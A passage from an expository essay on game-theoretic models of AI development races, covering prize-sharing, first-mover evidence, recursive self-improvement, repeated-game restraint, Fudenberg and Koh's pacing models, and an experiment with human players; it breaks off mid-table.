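Prize-sharing works on the other side of the comparison by making second place better. Tan suggests a treaty version of the windfall clause, an earlier proposal for AI companies to commit themselves to sharing extraordinary profits. The share has to be surprisingly large:

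| Follower's share of the prize | Preemption threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 30% | 50 |
| 40% | 100 |
| 45.5% | 220 |
| 50% | No value is high enough |

If the harm from a disaster is set at 100, the suicide region disappears when the winner gives the loser about 45.5% of the prize. If the harm is 1,000, the share has to be 49.5%. It is hard to believe that a winner able to dominate everyone else would hand over nearly half the prize, since the loser couldn't enforce the promise. Prize-sharing is more credible when winning falls well short of dominance, but then the loser also has less to fear.

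Tan also expects better monitoring to have mixed effects. A leader that sees its rival is years away has time for safety work, but a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

### What being first has been worth

Tan sets the follower's share close to zero because he assumes that AGI would bring dominance. In ordinary markets, though, followers often do well. Lieberman and Montgomery reviewed the evidence in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). Pioneers can gain from experience, patents, control of scarce resources, and customers who find it hard to switch. But later entrants can copy the pioneer for less than it spent, learn from its mistakes, and adopt a newer technology while the pioneer is still committed to the old one.

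Early studies overstated pioneers' success, partly because they surveyed surviving companies. For *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, including pioneers that had disappeared. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that their average market share was 10%. The companies that led these markets during their early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Chux, for instance, sold disposable nappies for decades before Procter & Gamble launched Pampers.

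AI companies have overtaken one another much faster than that. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the early summer of 2026. The median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

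These figures track models, so they include cases where a company kept the lead by replacing its own model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-pro comes directly after its o3. The differences at the top are also too small for the index to measure reliably. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, each with a margin of error several points wide. The count therefore probably exaggerates how often one company overtook another, but it is still hard to see a lasting advantage in it.

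Followers outside the leading group are months behind:

| Follower | Average lag on the index | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, which anyone can download | 4 months, or 8 points | Since January 2026 |
| Best Chinese models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Since 2023 |

Both lags are Epoch AI's estimates. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would be closer to seven months of progress than four. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a furniture assembly test on which it was about seven months. Epoch AI points out that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. American companies have often overtaken one another in that time, but no Chinese company has taken the lead.

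Late entrants have also found customers. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, reported that its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist DeLong reasoned that if the top model's edge over the rest has shrunk from 26% to 6%, the market is no longer winner-take-all. His percentages don't mean much, because the index's zero point is arbitrary, but the frequent changes of leader support his conclusion.

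Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions even a tiny head start lets one firm preempt its rivals, and the race degenerates into a monopoly. But if a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader, competition may stay vigorous. AI companies appear able to leapfrog one another, and they may race hard because no lead has lasted.

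### When a small lead could become decisive

A lead of a few months could matter enormously if it brought a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as an essential premise of the case for racing. Without such an advantage, they argue, the race has no clear finish line, and coming second is much less frightening because the others can resist the winner together and may eventually catch up.

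The main reason to expect such an advantage is that AI systems may take over AI research. Suppose the leader's progress speeds up tenfold once its systems reach a certain level, and its rival reaches that level four months later. At today's pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a four-month lead is about 5 points. At ten times that pace, the same four-month lead is about 47 points, roughly twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

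This kind of speed-up would depend on how strongly AI feeds back into its own development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model two effects of better algorithms. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or, more often, harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which help with research. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1% through the two effects combined, progress accelerates without any more staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. For example, if accumulated knowledge contributes 0.5% and AI's help 0.3%, the total is 0.8% and growth slows down. If AI's help rises to 0.6%, the total is 1.1% and growth speeds up.

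From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each point on Epoch's index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. With the index rising 14 points a year, 9% compounds to slightly more than a threefold productivity gain each year, and 15% would compound to a sevenfold gain. They therefore don't think a self-sustaining acceleration is happening, but they see ample evidence that the effect has been getting stronger and don't rule one out in the near future. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the researchers called this calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

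Some evidence suggests that the feedback is already considerable. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that AI is doing more and more of the work of AI development. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports company figures that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company's coding agent came out, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, though, and the company is reporting on its own product. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. The chart measures how much researchers use AI, not how much faster they make discoveries.

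Direct tests of research ability have been less impressive. METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster in 82 steps. The volunteers needed roughly 16 hours for each further 1% improvement. The AI models could each spend up to $10,000 but made only small contributions, The Decoder reported. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, in response to observers who say that AI is still picking only the low-hanging fruit of research. Newer models may do better, so these results are a better guide to the spring of 2026 than to the next few years.

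Even a real acceleration could stall before it made anyone dominant. Shortages of human judgement, data or chips for experiments might hold research back. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. An AI could become extremely good at making AI training more efficient without improving as fast at anything else, and military power depends on many other capabilities. A state would also have to turn its software lead into weapons or industry. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by JS Denain and Anson Ho that predictions of rapid, AI-driven technological change often lack serious analysis of how hard the technology would be to build.

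The first-mover advantage also depends heavily on how much of the leader's progress its rivals can share. While the leader sells its best model, followers can use that model in their own research. If it keeps the model to itself, they can't, and they may not know how far behind they are. Willison guessed that OpenAI's spending rose steeply in late July because it gave staff early access to GPT-6 Astra, which it released later. If he is right, public rankings then understated the lead by several weeks of progress. That gap is small at today's pace but would be much larger if progress accelerated.

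An acceleration would also increase how much a developer loses by holding back alone. A leader that pauses for a month at today's pace loses about 1 point of its lead, but it would lose about 12 if progress were ten times faster. The temptation to break an agreement would grow in the same way, so rivals would probably find it easier to agree on a joint pause before an acceleration than during one.

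## Racing and restraint when rivals can respond over time

If a developer breaks an agreement to hold back, its rival may stop holding back too within a few weeks. Most of the models so far ignore this because each player chooses only once. Real companies and governments change course many times, and each can base its next move on what the other has just done. This can make restraint stable even between players who would certainly race if they had only one choice.

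### The grim trigger

The two bakeries face the same choice every week. Suppose each baker follows a rule that game theorists call the grim trigger. She stays shut on Sundays until either shop opens on one, and from then on she opens every Sunday forever. A baker who breaks the truce gains 200 that week, earning 1,200 instead of 1,000. From the next week on, both shops open and she loses 150 a week, earning 850 instead of 1,000.

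Let δ be the probability, each week, that both shops will still be in business the week after. She can then expect δ/(1 − δ) further weeks, and keeping the truce is at least as good as breaking it if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In this example the threshold is 200/350, or about 57%, which two established shops would easily meet. The threat is also believable, because a shop's best reply to a neighbour who opens is to open too.

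Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, because they knew it before anyone published it. If the players are patient enough and the game has no known end, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. The theorem shows that restraint is possible but doesn't predict it. Two bakers who open every Sunday forever are also in equilibrium, so repetition makes their prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt.

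In theory, the truce fails if both bakers know when their competition will end. Suppose they know the council will demolish the street after ten weeks. Nothing they do in week ten can affect later weeks, so both open. Since both will open in week ten regardless, staying closed in week nine can't preserve the truce, so they open then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first.

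Under the grim trigger, a single mistake also ends the truce permanently. If there is a 2% chance each week that one baker wrongly believes the other has opened, the truce lasts about a year on average. Milder rules, under which a baker punishes a breach for a few weeks and then returns to restraint, survive mistakes better but deter breaches less.

### When one success ends the race

The threat that a rival will race later does little to deter a country that expects to have won by then. Abraham and colleagues model this problem with a repeated version of their game. In each round, two countries choose between restraint and racing, and AGI arrives with a fixed probability. If it arrives, they get the payoffs of the one-round game and the game ends. If it doesn't, each collects an interim return, such as the income from better AI products, and they choose again.

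Take the earlier illustration with a racing cost c of 5, where racing alone brings an advantage of 12 and the single game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, and both follow the grim trigger. A country that starts racing gets its advantage only if AGI arrives in that same round. If AGI arrives later, both countries have been racing, their chances are even again, and the country that started it bears the cost of 5 for nothing. Restraint therefore holds if

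c > (chance of AGI per round) × (0.5 − x)(A − B),

which means a chance below 5/12, or about 42%.

A round can represent the time a country needs to notice that its rival is racing and respond. Suppose AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in any month. If the rival responds within a month, racing first brings an expected advantage of only 0.36. If the rival takes a year, the chance that AGI arrives by then is 31% and the expected advantage is 3.7, still less than the cost. Restraint fails only if the rival takes more than about a year and a half to respond.

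Returns earned before AGI arrives can support or undermine restraint. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, an average of nine rounds pass without it. If both countries earn 0.5 more per round when they race than when they hold back, restraint fails, although both would still be slightly better off with it. If they instead earn 1 more per round by holding back, restraint survives even when a country racing alone can earn an extra 5 in the round before its rival responds. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely in any one round and when holding back brings higher returns in the meantime. But a long wait also gives the interim returns more weight, and those returns probably favour racing for AI companies, because customers pay for better models.

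If each country has to keep one policy until AGI arrives, it can't respond to its rival, so the grim trigger is unavailable. Restraint then has to be the better choice even without the threat of retaliation. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, holding back has to yield about 0.8 more in every round than racing against a rival who holds back.

Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI constant from round to round, which they acknowledge as a limitation and which is perhaps the model's most important one. Suppose both countries know that the chance per round will rise above 42% on a certain date and stay there. They will race from that date whatever has happened before. In the round just before it, the threat of future racing deters neither country, because both will race later anyway, so they race in that round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, as in the example of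 the condemned street, so both countries race from the start. Restraint can survive if nobody knows when the dangerous period will begin, which is roughly the situation with AGI, but a visible acceleration of AI research would reduce that uncertainty.

The chance of AGI in this game also doesn't depend on whether anyone races. Racing changes who builds it first and how safely, but not when it arrives. In a model of pacing, the developers' choices have to determine how fast capabilities advance.

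### Two companies that can change speed at any moment

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a model to ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

Each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, meaning the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle without risk, advances at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading company's capability is at or below this limit. Above it, there is a risk of disaster, which can grow as the gap widens. Pausing above the limit doesn't remove the risk until safety catches up. The risk depends only on the leader's position relative to the limit, so a company adds no danger by racing while it is behind.

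At any moment, a company's profit is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β. With α = 2 and β = 1, an advance of 0.1 raises a company's own profit by about 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. If both advance by 0.1, both profits rise by about 11%. A disaster permanently ends the profits of both companies.

A hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes per unit of time, given that it hasn't struck yet. A constant hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time. In a race the hazard may keep growing, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make an endless race, starting from the safe limit, worth as much to the companies as it is under the real, changing hazard.

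Their main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

In this theorem's equilibria, each company bases its choices only on the current positions of both companies and of safety, not on past actions. Neither company punishes the other, so pacing here doesn't depend on a grim trigger.

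To see where the cutoffs come from, suppose the companies are level with each other and exactly at the safe limit. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without any risk. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard. A constant hazard reduces the expected value of future profits just as slower growth does, so racing together is better for them when the hazard is smaller than the extra growth, (1 − g)(α − β). Below this cutoff the companies are in deadlock. Both would rather race together than pace together, so an agreement to pace would make them worse off.

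The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races whatever the leader does. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether the leader races or paces, so β does not affect the cutoff. By pacing, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth but avoids the hazard as long as it stays ahead. Above this cutoff, the leader does better by holding back for a while, even though its rival never does.

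### How the chance to respond changes the game

In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, g is 0.5, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time. The hazard lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so racing and pacing are both possible.

A variant of this case shows how much the chance to respond matters. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 anywhere above the safe limit, and each company has to choose a speed at the start and keep it forever. The model's formulas then give these payoffs for a company, as multiples of its initial rate of profit:

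| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company paces** | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| **Company races** | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the dominant strategy, so both companies race and get 0.345, although each would get 0.400 if both paced. But if each company can see the other speed up and respond at once, neither can get the 0.417 from racing while its rival keeps pacing. Each then has to choose between pacing together for 0.400 and racing together for 0.345. The ability to respond thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which restraint is stable without a law or treaty. Racing remains an equilibrium too, because two companies that both expect an endless race will both race.

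The hazards in this example are very high, partly because the companies care only about lost profit. If racing instead of pacing made both companies' profits grow by an extra 50 percentage points a year, the hazard would have to be 0.5, a 39% chance of disaster each year, before they preferred to pace together. By that standard, fast-growing AI companies interested only in profit would probably be in deadlock. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took some account of the harm to society. With a constant hazard, companies that considered a disaster ten times as bad as losing all their future profits would prefer to pace together at a tenth of the hazard, or about a 5% chance of disaster a year. Most executives presumably consider extinction worse than bankruptcy, but it is unclear how much this affects their companies' decisions.

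### Why a leader may wait for its rival

In the pacing equilibrium, when one company is ahead, the follower races until it catches up. Surprisingly, if the leader is at the safe limit and its lead is not too big, it paces and lets this happen. After that, both companies pace.

The leader can't expect the follower to slow down before it reaches the frontier, because until then the follower's progress brings it profit and no danger. Once the companies are level, either would create a risk for itself by going faster, so by waiting for the follower to catch up, the leader gives it a reason to limit its speed.

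In the worked case, the leader has a capability of 0.20, exactly at the safe limit, and the follower has 0.10. If the leader paces, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The outcome depends on what the leader expects to happen next:

| What the leader does | Payoff to the leader |
|---|---|
| Races immediately, as does the follower | 0.3448 |
| Paces until the follower catches up, and then both race | 0.3396 |
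| Paces until the follower catches up, and then both pace | 0.370 |

Against a rival that always races, a leader that slows down gains a short safe period but loses its lead. Its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing, so racing remains an equilibrium. But if the leader can go back to racing, it loses fairly little by trying restraint compared with what it could gain. Given these payoffs, the leader should wait if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will pace after catching up.

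A bigger lead makes waiting less attractive, because the leader has more to give up and must wait longer. In this example, a lead of more than about 0.29 makes endless racing worth more than waiting. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that a big lead lets a team take more care, because in their model a careful team gives up nothing as long as it still finishes first. Here a lead brings extra profit continuously, and waiting uses up the lead.

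Companies that have already gone far above the safe limit may not return to it, because pausing would mean giving up a lot of growth while the danger continued until safety caught up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched companies prefer racing on to pausing once they are more than about 0.06 above the limit, which they reach after racing past it for only 0.12 units of time. This is true even in the equilibrium in which they would have paced from the start. If the model is right, a plan to race now and slow down when it becomes dangerous may fail, because by then the companies may no longer want to slow down.

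### Faster safety progress and patience

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies that pace can then move faster and give up less. With the same profits and a constant hazard of 0.9, the cutoffs change as follows:

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.9 | Only racing |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Racing or pacing |
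| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Only pacing |

If the hazard grows with distance from the limit, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because it keeps the racing companies closer to the limit. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the benefit to pacing if the hazard rises at most in proportion to distance. But because of it, safety progress alone may not solve the problem. When the hazard is exactly proportional to distance and not too steep, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

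This seems to contradict Stafford and colleagues' finding that safer technology can cause more disasters, but the improvements they studied make a risky attempt less likely to go wrong. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a lower hazard at any given distance favours racing. Raising g instead increases how capable a system can be without any risk. Research that lets companies safely use stronger systems should therefore encourage restraint, while research that only makes reckless development somewhat safer may not.

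More patient companies are also more likely to pace if the hazard grows during a race, because the greatest danger then comes later and less patient companies give it less weight. If the hazard is constant above the limit, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs.

Fudenberg and Koh also let the companies respond to each other's past conduct, which makes the grim trigger possible again. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat of endless racing can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both companies prefer pacing to racing. Because no threat can hold companies to an arrangement that both like less than the punishment, the lower cutoff stays the same, and punishment doesn't help companies pace at hazards where they couldn't before.

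Cooperation between the companies isn't necessarily safe either. When a company's own progress is profitable enough relative to the discount rate and the hazard, both companies can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. A private agreement that benefits both companies could therefore expose everyone else to more danger than steady pacing would.

### Hidden models

All of this assumes that each company immediately sees what the other is doing. In practice, companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag before deployment. A new model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when the company deploys it.

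A company that secretly starts to race now has the whole lag before its rival can react. It builds a lead equal to the lag times (1 − g), and it keeps that lead if both race afterwards. A company whose rival would respond at once gets 0.345 from racing in the constant-hazard example, and one whose rival would never respond gets 0.417. With a lag, the payoff is somewhere between the two, and pacing survives only while that payoff is no more than 0.400. Solving the model's equation for this lag gives:

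| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Below the lower cutoff, pacing isn't stable no matter how quickly the companies deploy. Between the cutoffs, longer lags gradually bring back the prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody can respond. Above the upper cutoff, a company would rather pace than race even if its rival never noticed. Both companies racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

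The units of time are arbitrary, so 0.61 doesn't correspond to any number of months. Whatever the units, the acceptable lag is longest when the danger is greatest. Companies that consider racing only slightly worse than pacing would need to learn about each other's internal models almost immediately.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the companies, like those Amodei has offered to admit, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. Shortening it may matter more than their model implies, because the model assumes that AI systems are harmless until they are deployed. A company can use an undeployed system to speed up its own research, and the system could also cause accidents.

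### Slow detection and weak trust

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models companies that can stop but never restart. The danger comes only from developing more powerful technology, not from using what already exists, so stopping ends the risk. If each company sees at once when the other stops, the race can't continue beyond a certain level of technology. At that level, a company knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. The same argument applies to more than two companies, because each one that stops gives the others a reason to follow.

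Slow detection can undo this result. A company that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the expected delay is too long, endless racing becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain eventually. With faster detection, every race ends, although it may go slightly too far because each company would like the other to stop first. In one numerical example, endless racing is an equilibrium only if detection takes more than 15 units of time on average. The threshold is this high because racing forever is worth only about 1.2 times current profit, compared with 10 times for stopping together.

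Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company fears its rival might be a type that never stops. Better detection can now do harm. It makes it cheaper to wait for proof that the rival has stopped, and if both companies wait for proof, neither stops. Suppose, in the same example, that each thinks there is only a 10% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all:

- If detection takes 2 units of time on average, both can stop at once in equilibrium, though endless racing is an equilibrium too.
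- If it takes 1.25 units, waiting for proof is too tempting, and the only possible outcome is endless racing.
- If it takes less than about 0.83 units, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company that stops first can count on a willing rival to follow quickly.

So a modest improvement in monitoring could make a race between suspicious rivals worse, although a large enough improvement would help. The example uses an extremely high hazard of 1, so even 10% trust can sometimes be enough. If the hazard were lower, the companies would need to trust each other more.

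### When information helps and when it hurts

The benefit of observation appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams can be more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. Roussel and colleagues similarly suggest that knowing how much capability superintelligence requires might encourage a confident front-runner to race.

These results come from games in which each side chooses only once. A team that learns its rival is close behind can work out how much safety to give up, and the rival has no later chance to respond, so information only helps the teams compete. In a continuing race, a company that can see its rival's conduct can also respond to it, and each has less to gain from speeding up if it knows the other will follow. Fudenberg and Koh point out that Armstrong's race is static, so the question of observing and responding doesn't arise.

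Capability reports can also reveal whether companies are showing restraint, so it is too simple to say that companies should reveal their conduct and hide their capabilities. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, companies observe capability and infer conduct from how fast it grows. A company that sees one report of a rival's powerful model learns mainly how close the race is. If reports are frequent, it can also tell whether the rival is keeping to the agreed pace. Evaluators who want to support restraint should therefore report regularly and quickly. A single disclosure late in a close race could do more harm than good.

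Rivals may also have no time to respond near the end of the race, when one more step could give a developer a permanent advantage. The single-choice models then fit better. Observation should therefore be most useful early, before any company is within one step of winning.

### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing is a decisive lead, one that would let a company shut its rival out. Profits in the model change smoothly with capability, and a follower's profits can keep growing even if it never catches up. Governments that talk about winning the race have a decisive lead in mind. If one were possible, a hidden lead would be far more tempting, and a leader would be far less willing to wait. If no lead proves decisive, as none has in the AI market so far, the model is a reasonable approximation for companies. It is less convincing for states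 that expect superintelligence to be decisive, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

The model has only two companies. With more, every company at the frontier would have to prefer pacing, because a single exception would push the frontier above the safe limit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that too many firms will race even at a loss, which suggests that the number of companies could matter a great deal.

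New companies could also enter the race. When the leaders pace themselves, a newcomer moving at full speed can reach the frontier more easily. This is harmless if the newcomer also paces itself once it catches up, but each additional newcomer raises the chance that at least one won't.

In the model, everyone knows the hazard and where the safe limit is. In reality, nobody knows either, and companies disagree about both. A company that believes the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff will race. As in the RAND model, its more worried rival will then race too, unless that rival believes the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a company may delay entering a market to learn from its rivals' experience, but that a first-mover advantage can instead make companies deploy too early.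 They find such a rush more likely when the companies' technologies are similar, as those of today's leading developers are.

No one in the model decides how much to spend on safety, either. The safe limit rises at the rate g whatever the companies do, so they can't speed it up or free-ride on each other's safety work. In practice, g depends partly on research that each company would like somebody else to pay for.

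Finally, the companies ignore harm to outsiders. Below the lower cutoff they are in deadlock, like the developers in the commons example whose harm fell mostly on outsiders, and better monitoring would not change that. Only liability, regulation or some other measure that raised their own losses from a disaster, or reduced their gains from speed, could move them into the range where pacing is possible.

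## How people and language models play an AI race game

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models work out the consequences of every speed they could choose. Real developers may instead copy whichever competitor seems to be doing well. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and three colleagues built a model of the race on that assumption in *To regulate or not*. Han later helped turn the model into a game that people, and then language models, could play.

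### Strategies that spread by imitation

The model has a population of 100 developers who compete in pairs. A developer that takes precautions advances one step per round and loses a small amount of its payoff, while one that skips them advances s steps per round without that loss. The first developer to finish takes the prize, and developers that finish together split it. A developer that never takes precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned but leaves its rival unharmed. A developer that skips them half of the time runs half that risk.

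Each developer follows one of three strategies. An always-safe developer takes precautions in every round, and an always-unsafe developer never does. A conditionally safe developer takes precautions in the first round and then copies its rival's choice from the previous round.

Every so often, a developer compares its average payoff per round with another developer's. The more the other earns, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. Profitable strategies therefore spread even if no one understands why they are profitable.

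In one example, the prize is 10,000, a safe team needs 100 rounds to reach it, and an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5). The prize is worth 100 for each round a safe team works. Sales along the way bring in at most 4 a round, so they hardly matter. Two safe teams finish together and split the prize, so each gets 50 a round. An unsafe team racing a safe one finishes in two-thirds of the time, so it gets 150(1 − p) a round on average and the safe team gets almost nothing. Two unsafe teams each get 75(1 − p) a round on average.

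Everyone does better if all are safe when 50 is more than 75(1 − p), which means a risk above one third. For any speed advantage, the condition is

p > 1 − 1/s.

But imitation favours safety only at much higher risks. Suppose half of the developers are always safe and half always unsafe. A safe developer meets each kind equally often and averages 25. An unsafe one averages 112.5(1 − p), which is more than 25 unless p is above about 78%. The general condition for safety to spread is

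p > 1 − 1/(3s),

and it also determines which of the two strategies is more likely to take over a large population in the long run. So between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads although all the developers would earn more if they were all safe.

The payoffs in this example translate into the standard games as follows:

| Risk of disaster (p) | T | R | P | S | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
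| 20% | 120 | 50 | 60 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe development |
| 50% | 75 | 50 | 37.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe development |
| 70% | 45 | 50 | 22.5 | 0 | Stag hunt | Unsafe development |
| 90% | 15 | 50 | 7.5 | 0 | Stag hunt | Safe development |

In the zone between 33% and 78%, the developers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67% and in a stag hunt above that. By the trust formula, a developer has to be 82% sure that its rival will develop safely when the risk is 70%, but only 18% sure when the risk is 90%. At 78%, the required trust falls to one half, which is the trust a developer should have in a rival drawn at random from a mixed population. Between 67% and 78%, then, reliable information about rivals could be enough to make safe development spread.

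Conditionally safe developers don't help when the race is short, because by the time one copies an unsafe rival, it is too far behind to catch up. Having five teams in each race instead of two makes matters worse by raising the upper end of the zone from 78% to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that beats the rest. Neither boundary changes if the disaster also ruins the rival, since the loser of a short race has almost nothing that a disaster could take away.

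### When the model recommends more risk

In the model, safety rules would do harm below the zone. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe teams earn 60 each per round, and a rule forcing both to be safe would cut this to 50. The teams are in a deadlock game, so they would be right to oppose the rule.

That conclusion is only about developers. *To regulate or not* calls their average payoff "social welfare", but its model doesn't include the harm a disaster could do to the public. If it did, rules could be worthwhile at risks well below 33%.

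The recommendations change if the prize is very distant. If it takes a million rounds to reach, it is worth only 0.01 a round, and income from sales determines which strategy spreads. The market pays 4 a round, which the two teams share in proportion to their speed, and precautions cost 1. Two safe teams therefore earn 1 each, and two unsafe teams earn 2 each as long as they avoid a disaster. If nobody catches teams that cut safety, all teams do better by being unsafe as long as the risk of disaster is below 50%.

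However, conditionally safe developers start to take over when the risk reaches 25%, because an unsafe rival can exploit them for only one round. Between 25% and 50%, the population is more careful than is good for it, and the paper advises governments to encourage risk-taking.

This advice depends on a questionable assumption in the payoff table, which gives a conditionally safe developer no risk of disaster when it plays against an unsafe one. The conditionally safe developer soon copies its rival and skips precautions in nearly every round. If it ran the same risk as its rival, it would take over only when that risk was above 50%, and the zone of excessive caution would disappear. Governments should therefore be wary of encouraging risk-taking based on this result.

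### Developers with unequal influence

In the models described so far, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put simulated developers on networks where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. On a regular grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the results barely changed. When a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe development became less common. The range of conditions in which it spreads against everyone's interest shrank but did not disappear.

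When the prize was close and safety was better for everyone, the hubs (the best-connected developers) tended to be safer than other developers. Making a few hubs permanently safe led many of the others to act safely too. This is probably because a hub takes part in more races and adds up the winnings from all of them, so its neighbours see that it is very successful and copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's winnings by its number of neighbours, the benefit of unequal connections almost disappeared.

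The few companies at the frontier of AI all compete with one another, so they resemble the original model more than a network with hubs. The network result is probably more relevant to the many smaller firms that follow the leaders' example.

### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this race. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other company.

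In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a company one step forward and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each player also earned money in the round:

| Payoff to the player | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player whose company had gone further won 100, worth £2, or each player got 50 if the companies were level. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from the rounds. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair's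 group. A player who lost the race always kept the earnings from the rounds.

Within a single round, the players are in deadlock, because each earns more from unsafe development whatever the rival does, and both earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe. The possible setback at the end changes this. The table below gives the expected payoffs over the whole game for players who make the same choice in every round. The required trust comes from the usual formula, and the last column shows what people did from the second round on.

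| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Required trust | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None is enough | 64.0% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% | 55.8% |
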